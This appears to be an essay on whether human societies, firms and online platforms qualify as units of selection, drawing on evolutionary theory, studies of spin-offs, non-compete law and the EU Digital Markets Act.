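In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) compares human societies with cells, animals and colonies and finds four important differences.

Societies have blurred boundaries. McShea defines an entity as a set of things that are better connected to each other than to anything outside, and argues that selection needs entities to act on. But someone's family may span several villages, her profession may span several countries, and her tennis club may include people outside both her family and her profession. He compares such overlapping groups to chocolates that have melted together in their box. Waring and Wood had already argued that people can belong to several groups, or switch between them, as long as the groups survive and reproduce. They seem right, but they assume that the groups reproduce.

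McShea doubts that human societies reproduce often enough for selection among them to build complex adaptations. Societies occasionally split, and Western states have founded many colonies in the past few hundred years, but he thinks most societies have no offspring. In his view, they mainly spread, which is selection by growth, and this is too slow and weak to build such adaptations.

Human specialisation is also reversible, since a firefighter can become a pianist, whereas a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. McShea thinks the lack of specialised reproducers matters most. Almost any small group of humans could have children and start a new society. To explain why this matters, he cites a model by the palaeontologist Carl Simpson. A colony without specialised reproducers has to found the next colony from a sample of its ordinary members, and a large sample will probably include some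 defective ones. If a colony keeps a few members just for reproduction, there is a good chance that none of them is defective, and the others can specialise further. Corals have no specialised reproducers and almost no division of labour, while bryozoans, which are tiny colonial animals, have both.

Finally, humans have not lost many parts by living in societies. Animal cells have fewer internal structures than free-living single-celled organisms, because the rest of the body does much of their work. Mitochondria have lost many of their genes, and some worker insects have lost their ovaries. Human brains may have shrunk over the past few thousand years, but a person can still survive alone in the wild, which none of her cells could do.

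People can change careers and their bodies remain intact, which is good evidence that humans have not followed the same path as bees. It is weaker evidence about whether societies are units of selection, because a society could vary, reproduce and pass on its differences without changing anyone's anatomy. A more direct problem for the idea that societies are units of selection is that they rarely reproduce. McShea leaves open the possibility that societies have become individuals by a different route.

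The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose work Nejad Kourki discusses, thinks it is hard to say which groups are competing. Hunter-gatherer bands consist of a few dozen people who come and go, so neighbouring bands differ little. The larger populations that share a language differ more, but they don't act as units. Hunter-gatherer communities also competed with few others and were slow to replace one another, yet people adapted to new conditions quite quickly. Sterelny concludes that selection among groups probably played only a minor role.

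### Nejad Kourki's argument

Nejad Kourki makes reproduction central to his case against a human transition. His argument has five steps:

1. A transition in individuality creates a new unit of selection. Cooperation, size and division of labour are not enough.
2. Units of selection have to reproduce autonomously, because selection builds complex adaptations by favouring some reproducing individuals over others.
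3. Human societies rarely reproduce autonomously. They mostly persist or grow, and they have nothing like a queen bee or a germ line.
4. Human societies have therefore not gone through a transition in individuality.
5. If we loosened the requirement so that societies qualified, the theory would no longer explain how wholes acquire adaptations, or distinguish a transition from an ordinary increase in complexity.

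He illustrates the last step with two attempts to get around the problem. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod accept that human groups lack reproductive specialists, so they look for fitness in groups of traditions instead, such as the techniques for hunting large animals. Nejad Kourki objects that a hunting technique is more like a trait than an individual. Andersson and Czárán propose a unit called the "sociont", roughly an early human community's shared way of life. Nejad Kourki finds it unclear whether a sociont is a group of people or a set of customs, and sees no reason to think it reproduces.

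Requiring units of selection to reproduce autonomously seems too strict, because viruses and other scaffolded reproducers evolve even though they need outside help to reproduce. An institution that needs such help could still be a unit of selection, provided it has offspring that resemble it. Traditions could also be units of selection even though they are unlike organisms, since genes are unlike organisms too and are also copied with outside help. But if traditions do evolve in this way, the societies that have them may still not be units of selection.

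Nejad Kourki is more convincing when he refuses to drop reproduction altogether. Without that requirement, the Roman Empire would count as a unit of selection under Carmel's table simply because it was large and had hundreds of occupations. Nejad Kourki does not reject evolutionary explanations of society in general. For example, groups may still have an interest in growing, and he thinks researchers could study how this affects cooperation.

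### A monastery, a colony and a constitution

The disagreement is easier to assess with smaller examples. Suppose a monastery in a celibate religious order sends some of its monks to found another, an ancient Greek city sends settlers to found a colony overseas, and a new state copies an older state's constitution. The candidate units are the monastery, the city and the text of the constitution. The table applies the five questions from the end of the previous section.

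| | Monastery | City | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there many of them? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do they make new ones? | Yes, with recruits from outside | Yes | Yes, with the help of drafters, if there is one main model |
| Do the new ones resemble their makers? | Yes, if monasteries differ and founders keep their own monastery's customs | Probably, if most settlers come from one city | Yes for a close copy, but not for a blend of many |
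| Does the resemblance affect success? | Possibly | Possibly | Doubtful, if states copy it because its country is powerful |
| Can the parts still reproduce outside? | Yes, since monks can leave and other orders can copy their practices | Yes, since settlers have children and can move | Yes, since drafters can copy single clauses |

Monks are celibate like worker bees, but they come from families outside the monastery, while worker bees are the offspring of their own colony. The monastery relies on those families somewhat as a virus relies on a cell. This does not disqualify it as a unit of selection, because it passes on a way of life rather than genes. That also weakens the objection that people still have children individually, since a monastery's customs do not depend on its members having children.

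Heredity is a more serious problem. If every monastery follows the same rule in the same way, there are no differences to inherit, just as with coffee shops that all follow one manual. Selection would require, for example, that a strict monastery's daughter houses also be strict, and that this strictness attract enough recruits to found more of them.

Carmel does not count Greek colonies as separate societies because they stayed in contact with their mother cities or other societies. Requiring isolation makes sense for testing whether people can live without existing societies, but it is a poor test of reproduction, because adult children who visit their parents are still their offspring. McShea treats colonisation as a kind of reproduction, but thinks it is too rare to build complex adaptations.

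Settlers might also marry local people and adopt their customs, gradually making the colony resemble its neighbours more than its mother city. Rainey's imaginary government had to forbid such mixing to keep its groups distinct. Conformity might help keep colonies distinct without a government, by leading newcomers to adopt the colony's customs. Historians could test for inheritance by comparing colonies' laws and rituals with those of their mother cities and of unrelated cities. They could then see whether any inherited differences affected how many further colonies each one founded.

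When a new state copies an older state's constitution, it reproduces the text but not the older state, because the new state would exist anyway. If the drafters model their parliament on one country's and their courts on another's, even the text has no definite parent. Sterelny thinks that most of what people learn has no definite parent either, because they combine what they learn from many others with what they find out for themselves.

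The disagreement about the constitution is therefore mostly about words, since people could agree on who copied which clauses and still argue about whether anything had reproduced. The wider debate is partly verbal too. Carmel, like Waring and Wood, emphasises how much people depend on groups, while McShea and Nejad Kourki ask whether groups have offspring. But agreeing on what "reproduction" means would not tell us how many daughter societies there have been, how closely they resembled their parents, or whether that resemblance affected how many daughters they had in turn. McShea points out that nobody has collected the data to answer these factual questions. Until someone does, monasteries and colonising cities are better candidates for units of selection than nations or empires, because they at least have identifiable offspring.

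## Whether firms reproduce and pass on their traits

Firms are easier to study than monasteries or ancient colonies because trade directories and company registers often record when a firm opened, when it closed and who founded it. There are also millions of firms, and many last only a few years, so there are many opportunities for selection among them. But to be units of selection, firms would also need to produce offspring that resemble them.

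### Routines

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines to genes. A routine is a way of working that a group has learned together. In a coffee shop, for example, one barista calls out an order, which prompts another to steam the milk. In *The Firm as an Interactor* (2004), Hodgson and Knudsen treat a routine as a capacity rather than behaviour, so the shop still has its routines at night when nobody is there. Each barista contributes habits, but the routine depends on how those habits fit together, so a barista who leaves cannot take all of it with her.

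Hodgson and Knudsen argue that routines are replicators. They borrow a test from Robert Aunger, which has four conditions: the original helps to cause the copy, the copy resembles the original, the information that makes them alike comes from the original, and one thing becomes two. If a barista moves to another café and teaches her new colleagues how her old café handled its queue, the routine meets all four. Hodgson and Knudsen admit that routines are less durable than genes and copy less accurately. They also suspect that organisations are worse imitators than people, whose ability to imitate evolved over millions of years.

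In their account, the firm is the interactor. They give four minimal conditions for this, in which ε is a small positive number:

1. If the firm expires, each of its routines has a probability of at least 1 − ε of expiring too.
2. The routines are part of the firm's structure and meet the outside world through it.
3. Replicators and interactors that are not components of the firm will probably survive its end, and it will probably survive the end of any one of them. In each case, the chance of expiring is below ε.
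4. The firm's properties determine how many successors its routines can be expected to have in a given environment.

A barista keeps her habits and genes when the shop closes, so by the first condition neither is a component of the firm. Teams usually break up when their firm fails, so they usually do not meet the third condition, and Hodgson and Knudsen do not generally count them as interactors.

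Takeovers are hard to fit into this scheme. A cat that eats a mouse destroys it, but a company that buys another may leave the acquired teams working as before. Hodgson and Knudsen compare the purchased firm to Jonah, who survived inside the whale, and suggest treating it as still alive. They add that such teams and their routines seldom survive intact.

The first condition holds only for a particular firm's copy of a routine. If rival cafés have already copied a queue system, the system will survive after the café that invented it closes. Hodgson and Knudsen think the fourth condition holds because other firms copy the routines of profitable ones, and profitable firms copy their own routines as they expand. Neither process requires a firm to have offspring, so their argument does not settle whether firms themselves are units of selection.

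### Two arguments that firms copy too badly

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) accepts that incompetent companies go bankrupt and that the survivors are therefore more competent on average, but he denies that this process can design a company. The same filtering makes stars that burn out quickly less common in the night sky. But a long-lived star does not pass its longevity on to new stars, so astronomers should not expect to find stars with intricate internal features that help them burn longer.

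Yudkowsky's main objection is about heredity. Much of a company's character comes from its senior managers, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. In his example, a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and DNA is copied accurately enough for the gene to last that long. A second gene that depends on the first can then evolve. He thinks companies have had ten generations at most. If a company produced a successor every 20 years, 768 generations would take more than 15,000 years.

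Poor copying also limits what a lineage can accumulate. Suppose each new company keeps half of its parent's distinctive traits and takes the rest from general business practice. After four generations, only a sixteenth of the original company's distinctive traits remain, so whatever selection favoured in that company has mostly been lost.

Yudkowsky concludes that people, rather than selection, design the complex features of companies. A new management system might take thousands of bits of information to describe, and knowing whether its users went bankrupt adds only a few more.

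In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen writes that companies vary and undergo selection, "but they don't have replication". If they did, he argues, the best ones would have copied themselves across every industry, and all of today's companies might descend from a single excellent company of 50 years ago. Instead, some companies remain much less efficient than others for decades, and a division that splits from a good company may lack whatever made that company good. He contrasts companies with software, which anyone who has it can copy exactly.

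Branwen sees bankruptcy as a slow check on the much faster process by which managers plan and learn from day to day. Managers may be wrong for years before bankruptcy removes some of them, and it provides only one bit of feedback about billions of decisions. Nobody can tell from it whether the cause was the wrong accountant, the wrong city or a new regulation.

His evidence rules out near-perfect copying among firms but not weak heredity, which would not lead to one lineage taking over. Yudkowsky's conclusion is narrower, and a commenter on his essay pointed out how much it leaves open. Selection can make a rare type common within a few generations without producing any new design. If companies that borrow heavily produced more offshoots than cautious ones, and those offshoots also borrowed heavily, an industry could become much more fragile long before anything as complex as an eye could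 evolve.

### How much heredity matters

Waring and Wood's formula for culture adds generation time to the breeder's equation, which predicts the effect of one generation of selection:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the parents' average trait value and the population's, counting each parent once per offspring. The heritability, h², is the share of that difference that offspring inherit, and the response, R, is the resulting change in the population's average.

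Suppose that inspectors score the management of every firm in an industry and the average is 50. The parents of the next generation of firms average 60, so S is 10 points. If h² is 0.1, then R is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the new firms average 51. If h² were 0.8, they would average 58. All of these numbers are illustrative. With h² at 0.1 and a generation time of 20 years, the industry would need 200 years of equally strong selection to gain 10 points, while a single firm might gain as much in a year by hiring a good manager from a competitor.

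Researchers could estimate heritability (h²) in real firms by comparing each new firm with the one its founder came from. If parent firms scored ten points above the average and their offspring scored one point above it, the estimate would be 0.1. This estimate is valid only if the resemblance comes from the parent. Two cafés on the same busy street may both do well without either having learned anything from the other.

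### Law firms and their offspring

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from law firms. In *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, Phillips (2002) used annual directories to follow all 513 law partnerships in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. He counted a firm as offspring if at least one of its founders had worked at another Silicon Valley law firm within the previous three years, and found 137 such firms. He then estimated how a firm's risk of failure depended on its parentage, controlling for its size, its age, its range of work and the number of lawyers who had left it.

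In their first six years, offspring failed at a rate about 38% lower than firms whose founders had no local experience, but the advantage then faded. Offspring could also inherit problems, since those whose parent had recently failed went on to fail at about twice the rate of other offspring. These extra failures did not come early in the offspring's life, which counts against another explanation Phillips considered, that the founder's departure had damaged both firms.

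The founder's rank also mattered. Firms started by former name partners, whose surnames had been part of their old firm's name, resembled their parents more closely than other offspring did, both in the number of associates per partner and in the kinds of law they practised. They were also less likely to fail than firms started by former associates. This is what we would expect if senior people carry more of a firm's routines, though firms founded by ordinary partners resembled their parents no more than those founded by associates. Name partners from large firms lost much of their advantage, perhaps because they brought habits that suited a big organisation.

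All this is evidence of some heredity, but we can't tell from it how much. Phillips did not test whether offspring resembled their own parents more than they resembled other law firms. Lawyers who stay at a firm until it collapses may also be worse lawyers, in which case their next firm would struggle even if they carried over none of the old firm's routines. Also, 376 of the 513 firms had no parent among the others, although some of their founders had probably worked at law firms elsewhere. These newcomers would dilute any effects of selection among the local firms.

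A parent firm's risk of failing rose more than fourfold just after one of its lawyers left to found a new firm, and the increase took years to subside. The increase was greater when parent and offspring practised the same kinds of law. Phillips controlled for departures in general, so the extra risk seems to come from losing a lawyer who starts a competing firm and may take colleagues and clients along. He also tested whether lawyers were just leaving firms that were already in trouble, and found that firms with a high predicted risk of failure were not significantly more likely to have offspring.

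Lawyers who leave a firm to start their own can copy its routines and take some of its clients. The old firm can still use the routines they copied, but it loses any client who follows them. Some of the new firm's early success may therefore come from resources it took, which would run out, rather than from routines it could pass on again.

### Lasers, disk drives and cars

Economists have found similar patterns among manufacturers founded by former employees of a competitor, which they call spin-offs or spin-outs. Klepper and Sleeper (2005), in *Entry by Spinoffs*, examined every company that entered the laser industry up to 1994 and concluded that spin-offs inherit knowledge from their parent companies that shapes what they are like when they start. Agarwal and colleagues (2004) studied the disk drive industry between 1977 and 1997 and found that more capable parents had spin-outs that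 knew more and were more likely to survive.

For selection to favour good management, well-run firms must also have more offspring. The evidence differs between industries. In the car and semiconductor industries, according to a presentation by Klepper, firms with larger market shares produced more spin-offs. In the disk drive industry, though, Agarwal and colleagues found that companies strong in both technology and pioneering new markets produced fewer spin-outs than those strong in only one. If the best firms are good at keeping their staff content, they may have few offspring. The selection differential could then be small or even negative, and high heritability would make things worse by spreading the traits of the firms that people wanted to leave.

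*Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital* (Klepper, 2007) traced every company that began making cars in the United States from 1895 to 1966. Klepper attributed the industry's concentration around Detroit to four successful early firms and their many successful spin-offs. In his theory, employees found spin-offs when they disagree with their employer and leave to try their own ideas. This counts against inheritance, since the founder wants to do something differently, but she may change one thing, such as the model of car, and keep nearly everything else.

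Pillai disputes this history in *Scaling Production*, arguing that Klepper judged firms mainly by how long they survived, ignoring how many cars they made, and that some of his most important spin-offs may not have been spin-offs. Detroit was also leading the industry by 1903 and was its undisputed centre by 1910, so later spin-offs from its early firms cannot explain how it came to lead. If Pillai is right, spin-offs contributed less to Detroit's rise than Klepper thought, but they may still have resembled their parent firms.

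Firms seldom intend to produce such spin-offs. Argyres and Mostafa, who also studied early American car makers, write that parents generate them "involuntarily". The harm to the parent may vary, however. *When Do Spinouts Enhance Parent Firm Performance?*, a study of American car makers from 1890 to 1986, notes recent work suggesting that earlier researchers overstated the harm, and looks for conditions in which the parent does better afterwards.

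### Copying a branch exactly

Chains copy their outlets deliberately and accurately. In *Replication as Strategy* (2001), Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski describe how a chain learns by trial and error what makes an outlet succeed, then uses a working outlet as a template for hundreds more. They recommend copying the template closely at first, even where local managers think they know better, because nobody fully understands which details matter.

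Szulanski and Robert Jensen (2006) found support for this when they followed a franchise as it expanded into a new country. The network barely grew while its managers adapted the system to local conditions in advance, but grew quickly once they copied the original closely. Winter, Szulanski and two colleagues later found that outlets of an American franchise were more likely to close if they sold more non-standard products.

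These results answer part of Yudkowsky's objection, since a chain with a good manual can open new outlets without duplicating its chief executive. But the outlets may then be as alike as the identical coffee shops, with no differences to inherit. Yudkowsky makes the same point about imaginary self-copying machines. If their instructions were encrypted so that the slightest error scrambled them, every working machine would be identical and they would hardly evolve. However, a strictly enforced manual gives the chain as a whole stable traits, and competition with other chains can act on those.

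### Where growth in productivity comes from

Economists have also measured how much of an industry's improvement comes from firms getting better and how much from better firms replacing worse ones. In *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan divided the growth in American manufacturing productivity between 1977 and 1987 among factories that stayed open, factories that opened and factories that closed.

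| Source of growth | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Continuing factories became more productive | 48% |
| Production shifted towards factories that were more productive at the start | −8% |
| Production shifted towards factories whose productivity was rising | 34% |
| New factories were more productive than those that closed | 26% |

Nearly half of the growth therefore came from improvement inside existing factories, which is closer to learning than to selection. The second and third rows correspond to selection by growth and together account for another 26%. The last row combines the closure of bad factories with the opening of good ones. The new factories might have had parents, but the calculation does not identify those parents, so it cannot separate reproduction from entry by complete outsiders.

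The same economists found that new shops replacing less productive ones accounted for nearly all the growth in output per worker in American retailing during the 1990s. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains. So retailing looks much more like a Darwinian population than manufacturing does, at least if we count shops rather than companies, since the same figures counted by company show a few chains getting bigger.

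### What departing employees may take with them

Employees can have children and can usually resign, but a firm may be able to stop them from founding a competitor. Its main tools are trade secret law and the non-compete clause, which bars someone from joining or starting a rival for a set period after leaving. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed to ban non-competes, it estimated that they bound about 30 million Americans, or nearly one worker in five.

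Michigan had long refused to enforce non-competes, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while reforming the state's antitrust law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) treated the repeal as a natural experiment in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, using patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers before and after it. Compared with inventors in other states that did not enforce non-competes, those in Michigan became about 8% less likely to move. The clauses seem to keep some employees from leaving, though far from all. The study counted moves between employers, so it is only indirect evidence about people who wanted to found their own firms.

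The Federal Trade Commission adopted a nearly complete national ban on non-competes in April 2024. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. Regulation of non-competes is therefore left mainly to the states. California will not enforce most of them, while a 2025 Florida law allows them to last up to four years for some well-paid employees. Even in California, a firm can sue a former employee who takes its trade secrets.

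Silicon Valley's many spin-offs therefore formed where it was unusually easy for employees to leave their employers. The law firms are a special case even within Silicon Valley, because professional rules across the United States generally forbid agreements that stop lawyers from practising after they leave a firm. Phillips's results might look different in an industry where most founders had to wait a year before competing.

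Non-compete clauses resemble policing in an insect colony, except that they can also stop the firm itself from reproducing. When honeybee workers eat each other's eggs, this suppresses reproduction by individual workers, but the colony can still reproduce by swarming. An employee who leaves to found a competitor is a part of the firm reproducing independently, but she is also how the firm reproduces, so a clause that stops her prevents both. Stronger non-competes may therefore make employees more like parts while making the firm less like a unit of selection, unless it can reproduce in some other way.

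### Franchises, spin-offs, mergers and subsidiaries

Business gives us several events that look like births, and they differ in what passes from the old firm to the new one.

| | What the new business receives | Parent | Room for inherited differences | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franchise outlet | A brand, a manual and training | Usually the chain's template rather than one outlet | Little, if outlets follow the manual | Limited by the franchise contract |
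| Spin-off | Its founders' knowledge, and sometimes colleagues and clients | Usually one former employer | More, since employers differ and founders keep some of their ways | Full, apart from non-competes and trade secrets |
| Merged firm | The staff, property and routines of two firms | Two firms, at least one of which stops operating separately | Some, but acquired routines often disappear | Full, though the acquired firm loses its own |
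| Subsidiary | Whatever its owner supplies | Its owner, if the owner founded it | Depends on how much the owner standardises | Its owner can sell it or close it |

A merger can produce a company with a new name and a mixture of old routines, but it is a poor candidate for reproduction because it reduces the number of firms. It may lead to new firms later. In Klepper's presentation, being acquired was one of the factors that made a firm more likely to produce spin-offs.

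Legal ownership of a subsidiary is weak evidence that the subsidiary inherited its traits from its owner. If a coffee company sets up a bakery business and staffs it with its own managers, the bakery may inherit a good deal from the company. If the company instead buys an 80-year-old bakery, it becomes the bakery's legal parent even though the two don't resemble each other. That bakery may have inherited its traits from another bakery that closed long ago, if it inherited them from any firm.

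A franchise outlet is at best a scaffolded reproducer, but it could still belong to a lineage if particular outlets trained the managers of later ones. Chains probably have the records to check whether new outlets resemble the ones where their managers trained.

Spin-offs are the best candidates for offspring among firms. They usually have a single identifiable parent, as 118 of the 137 law firms did, and they seem to inherit some of its ways of working. Phillips also found weak evidence that spin-offs with several parents were more likely to fail, perhaps because their founders had to reconcile different practices. But he and Klepper mostly measured whether spin-offs survived. Selection by reproduction would require successful spin-offs to produce more spin-offs than others do, and adaptations could build up only if the spin-offs of spin-offs kept the traits that had made the original firms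 successful.

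## Whether platforms turn the businesses on them into parts

Starting a firm does not always make the founder independent. A barista who leaves a coffee chain to open her own café may get half her orders through a delivery app, whose owner decides how high the café appears in the list, what commission she pays and whether she can stay. The app's owner is a platform, a firm that sets the terms on which others trade, publish or work. Amazon's marketplace, Apple's App Store and Uber are examples.

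We could see a platform as an environment in which sellers, drivers or apps compete, much as cells compete in a pond. Any units of selection would then be the sellers or their ways of working. Or we could see the sellers as parts of the platform, like the cells of an animal. The two views can overlap, since a body is also an environment for its cells. But calling sellers parts of a larger unit of selection also implies that they have lost much of their ability to reproduce outside the platform, and that platforms have offspring that resemble them.

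### A pond with an owner

A platform can act as a kind of ecological scaffold, like the reeds in Rainey's pond, by separating, ranking, removing and replacing its sellers.

A platform separates the businesses on it by giving each one an account with its own ratings and sales history, which keeps good sellers distinct from bad ones.

The platform then ranks the businesses on it. *The duality of reputation portability* (Tran Nhat, Thäter and Teubner, 2024) describes freelancing sites where an algorithm sorts workers by ratings, skills and experience. Clients rely heavily on the order because they cannot compare everyone. Workers near the top get more jobs and therefore more ratings, which keep them near the top. Because a small early lead can grow in this way, success depends partly on luck and position, which Godfrey-Smith treats as a mark of a marginal Darwinian population.

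Platforms also remove people, often with an algorithm that deactivates the accounts of poor performers. A platform's owner can choose and change the standard that sellers must meet, whereas a mat of cells collapses under its own weight.

The comparison with the pond becomes weak when a seller is replaced. Successful mats have offspring because their cells settle on empty reeds. When a marketplace removes a seller of phone cases, it earns its commission from whoever takes over her sales. That may be an existing rival, which is selection by growth, or a newcomer with no connection to any other seller. A successful seller has something like offspring only if the newcomer is that seller's own second shop, a former employee or a close imitator.

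Platforms therefore provide much of a scaffold but usually do not ensure inheritance. Sellers can easily imitate each other because listings are public, but a shop that borrows from five bestsellers has no definite parent. A single practice, such as a way of photographing phone cases, is a better candidate for a unit of selection than the shop that uses it.

### What a seller has to leave behind

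Sellers can't easily move their ratings to another platform. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, measured how losing ratings affects sellers in the online trade in illegal drugs, where no court will enforce a contract. Two marketplaces, Evolution and Agora, had over 90% of the trade. In March 2015 Evolution's administrators took the site offline and disappeared with about $34 million of their users' bitcoins. Many of its sellers moved to Agora, where they had to open new accounts without ratings, but the researchers could still recognise them by their public encryption keys.

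The sellers' prices fell gradually, by up to 9% after seven to nine weeks, and recovered after 12 or 13 weeks, about as long as a new seller needed to earn a high rating. The average seller lost about $4,800 in revenue.

The penalty was fairly mild, but Evolution's buyers had to move too, and many of them probably went to Agora. A seller who leaves a marketplace that is still running leaves most of the buyers behind. The price figures also exclude sellers who gave up instead of starting again.

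In *Lock-In Effects in Online Labor Markets*, Ciotti, Hornuf and Stenzhorn tested whether portable ratings make people more willing to leave a platform. They put people who did small paid tasks online in an imaginary labour market with two platforms. They analysed the choices of 1,622 participants, after excluding those who gave invalid answers or seemed inattentive. Good work earned good ratings, which brought higher wages. From the fourth round onwards, a platform might start charging a fee. Some participants lost their ratings when they switched platforms and others kept them.

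| | Switched in the round before the fee | Switched when the fee arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings stayed behind | 18.3% | 23.3% |
| Ratings moved with the worker | 30.7% | 54.5% |

The fee increased switching by 5 percentage points when workers could not take their ratings with them and by 23.8 points when they could. Each extra point of average rating reduced a worker's chance of leaving by nearly 8 percentage points, so the workers a rival platform would most like to attract may be the hardest to attract. But the sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, so nobody was giving up a reputation built over years. Of the 932 people who would have earned the same or less on the other platform, 194 switched anyway, which the researchers attribute to a sense of fairness.

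Customer data is another obstacle. A platform that handles every order can see who buys what and how often, while a seller may have no way to contact her regular customers after she leaves. If the platform's owner also sells its own goods, it can use her sales figures to decide which of her products to imitate, and her ideas may then spread while her own business suffers.

Sellers may also depend on a platform's warehouses, payment system or software, and companies that rent computing power face a similar problem. Tech Policy Press's *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that three American firms have more than 65% of the EU's cloud market, and that customers complain of difficulty moving their data and making different firms' systems work together. This resembles a cell's dependence on its body, but a business can find another warehouse or rewrite its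 software, while a mitochondrion cannot recover the genes it has lost.

Roughly half of platform workers use several platforms, according to surveys that Tran Nhat and colleagues cite. A liver cell cannot belong to two bodies, so these workers look more like independent organisms than parts of a platform. But the other half may have no alternative, and contracts can restrict even those who have one. Booking.com, for example, used to stop hotels from offering better terms elsewhere.

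### Ten thousand reviews

Suppose a seller of coffee grinders has collected 10,000 reviews on a marketplace over five years, or about 40 a week. If one buyer in ten leaves a review, she sells about 400 grinders a week. The marketplace then raises its commission, and she moves to a competing marketplace.

She can take her stock, staff, suppliers and knowledge of which grinders break, but she leaves behind her reviews, her search ranking and any customers who don't come looking for her. If she gets a tenth of her former orders on the new site, she will receive four reviews a week and need 48 years to reach 10,000 again. The drug sellers' quick recovery suggests she won't need nearly that many to look trustworthy. Her bigger problem may be surviving on 40 orders a week until more buyers find her.

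If she could bring her reviews, buyers would probably discount them. Tran Nhat and colleagues asked 239 people to choose among four freelancers on one of two fictional sites, and sometimes also showed them ratings from the other site. They estimated that an imported rating counted about 35% as much as a local one. At that rate, her 10,000 reviews would count as much as about 3,500 local ones.

The 35% is a rough estimate. No freelancer in the experiment had more than 1,475 imported ratings, and the model behind the estimate predicted that about 30% of people would choose a particular freelancer, but 59% did. The researchers' regression results imply a ratio of a little over 40%.

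Other experiments suggest that her reviews might help only at first, or not at all. Corten, Kas and colleagues (2023), in *The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust*, found that imported ratings increased trust only when they came from the same type of job and the worker had no local ratings. Tran Nhat and colleagues found an effect even when workers had local ratings, perhaps because their participants compared several workers instead of judging one. Hesse, Teubner and Adam (2022), in *In Stars We Trust*, found that importing a rating could help or harm, depending on how good it was.

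Portable ratings could also make it harder for other sellers to compete, because top sellers from one platform could come to dominate another. On one of the fictional sites, when nobody could import ratings, 31 of 60 people chose the freelancer with the most ratings, 344, and 8 chose a particular competitor. In another group of 60, that competitor had 124 local ratings and 1,475 from elsewhere, and 22 people chose the competitor while 19 chose the former leader. On Fiverr, a real site for freelancers, about 48% of workers had no ratings to take anywhere.

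The grinder seller's move would not be reproduction, because the seller would still have only one business. Opening a second shop on the new site while keeping the first would be closer to reproduction, and portable reviews would make that easier too. They would help an employee who left to start her own grinder business much less, because the reviews would belong to her old employer's account. If spin-offs are the best candidates for firms' offspring, non-compete clauses may limit reproduction more than the loss of ratings does.

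### What the Digital Markets Act changes

The EU's Digital Markets Act tries to make very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, fairer and easier to compete with. According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the Act covers 23 services belonging to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The first of these companies had to comply from March 2024. Several of the Act's duties make it easier for a business to keep operating or grow outside a platform.

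| Duty | What it makes possible | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Give businesses free access to the data they and their customers generate | A seller can use her sales history elsewhere, for instance to get a loan | Customers must agree before she gets their personal data |
| Let users transfer their own data | A buyer can give another shop her purchase history | She has to know about the option and use it |
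| Let businesses offer better terms elsewhere | A hotel can charge less on its own website | Some hotels say that algorithms still penalise them for it |
| Let app developers tell customers about outside offers | A developer can build a direct relationship with its customers | Customers may prefer to stay in the app store |
| Make large messaging services work with smaller ones | People can leave WhatsApp and still message friends who use it | The duty does not cover social networks |

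The last duty is interoperability, which means that separate services can work together. It lets a participant who leaves a platform stay connected to the people still on it, whereas data portability only lets her take her data. The Commission decided in 2026 that it was too early to extend this duty to social networks, citing technical difficulties and limited demand.

Portability rules still don't fully cover reviews. Ciotti and colleagues explain that lawyers have generally read the right to data portability in the EU's privacy law as excluding ratings, because reviewers supply them. Even if the grinder seller can download her reviews, the Digital Markets Act does not require another marketplace to display them. *Takeaway Trust*, which combined a consumer survey with data from a real marketplace, found that consumers were generally open to imported ratings but that nobody had yet worked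 out an adequate way to present them.

The Commission imposed its first fines under the Act in April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers told customers about other ways to pay, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between sharing their data and paying a subscription. Punto Informatico's *Digital Markets Act* reports that both companies appealed. Apple also challenged an order to make its devices work better with other companies' smartwatches and similar products.

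In July 2026, after an investigation of more than two years, the Commission fined Google €890 million. Of this, €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million was for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside its Play Store (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*). Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches* reports that Google had 60 days to comply and argued that the changes would remove features that Europeans love.

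None of these fines was for refusing to let a business take its data elsewhere. The app store penalties come closest to the grinder seller's problem, because they concern a business's freedom to keep its customers. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that all the gatekeepers now give businesses more data, and that about 40 companies have connected to the tools for transferring users' data. It does not report how many businesses then moved or opened a second shop, and we would need that number to judge whether the Act has restored independent reproduction.

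There is better evidence that rules can change which businesses succeed on a platform. Mozilla says the number of daily Firefox users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France after the Act required Apple to offer a choice of browsers. In March 2024 the Commission began examining whether Amazon favours its own brands over other sellers' products, but it had not finished by April 2026.

### Dependence without a new unit

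Even if sellers lose all their independence, they may not become parts of a new unit of selection. Domestic silk moths can barely fly and would not survive long without people, but their dependence has not made silk farms into organisms. For platforms to be units of selection, there would have to be many of them, and they would have to produce new platforms that inherit their differences. Seven gatekeepers are a very small population, and they mostly persist and grow. When Amazon opens a marketplace in another country, it looks more like growth than reproduction, as when a coffee chain opens another branch.

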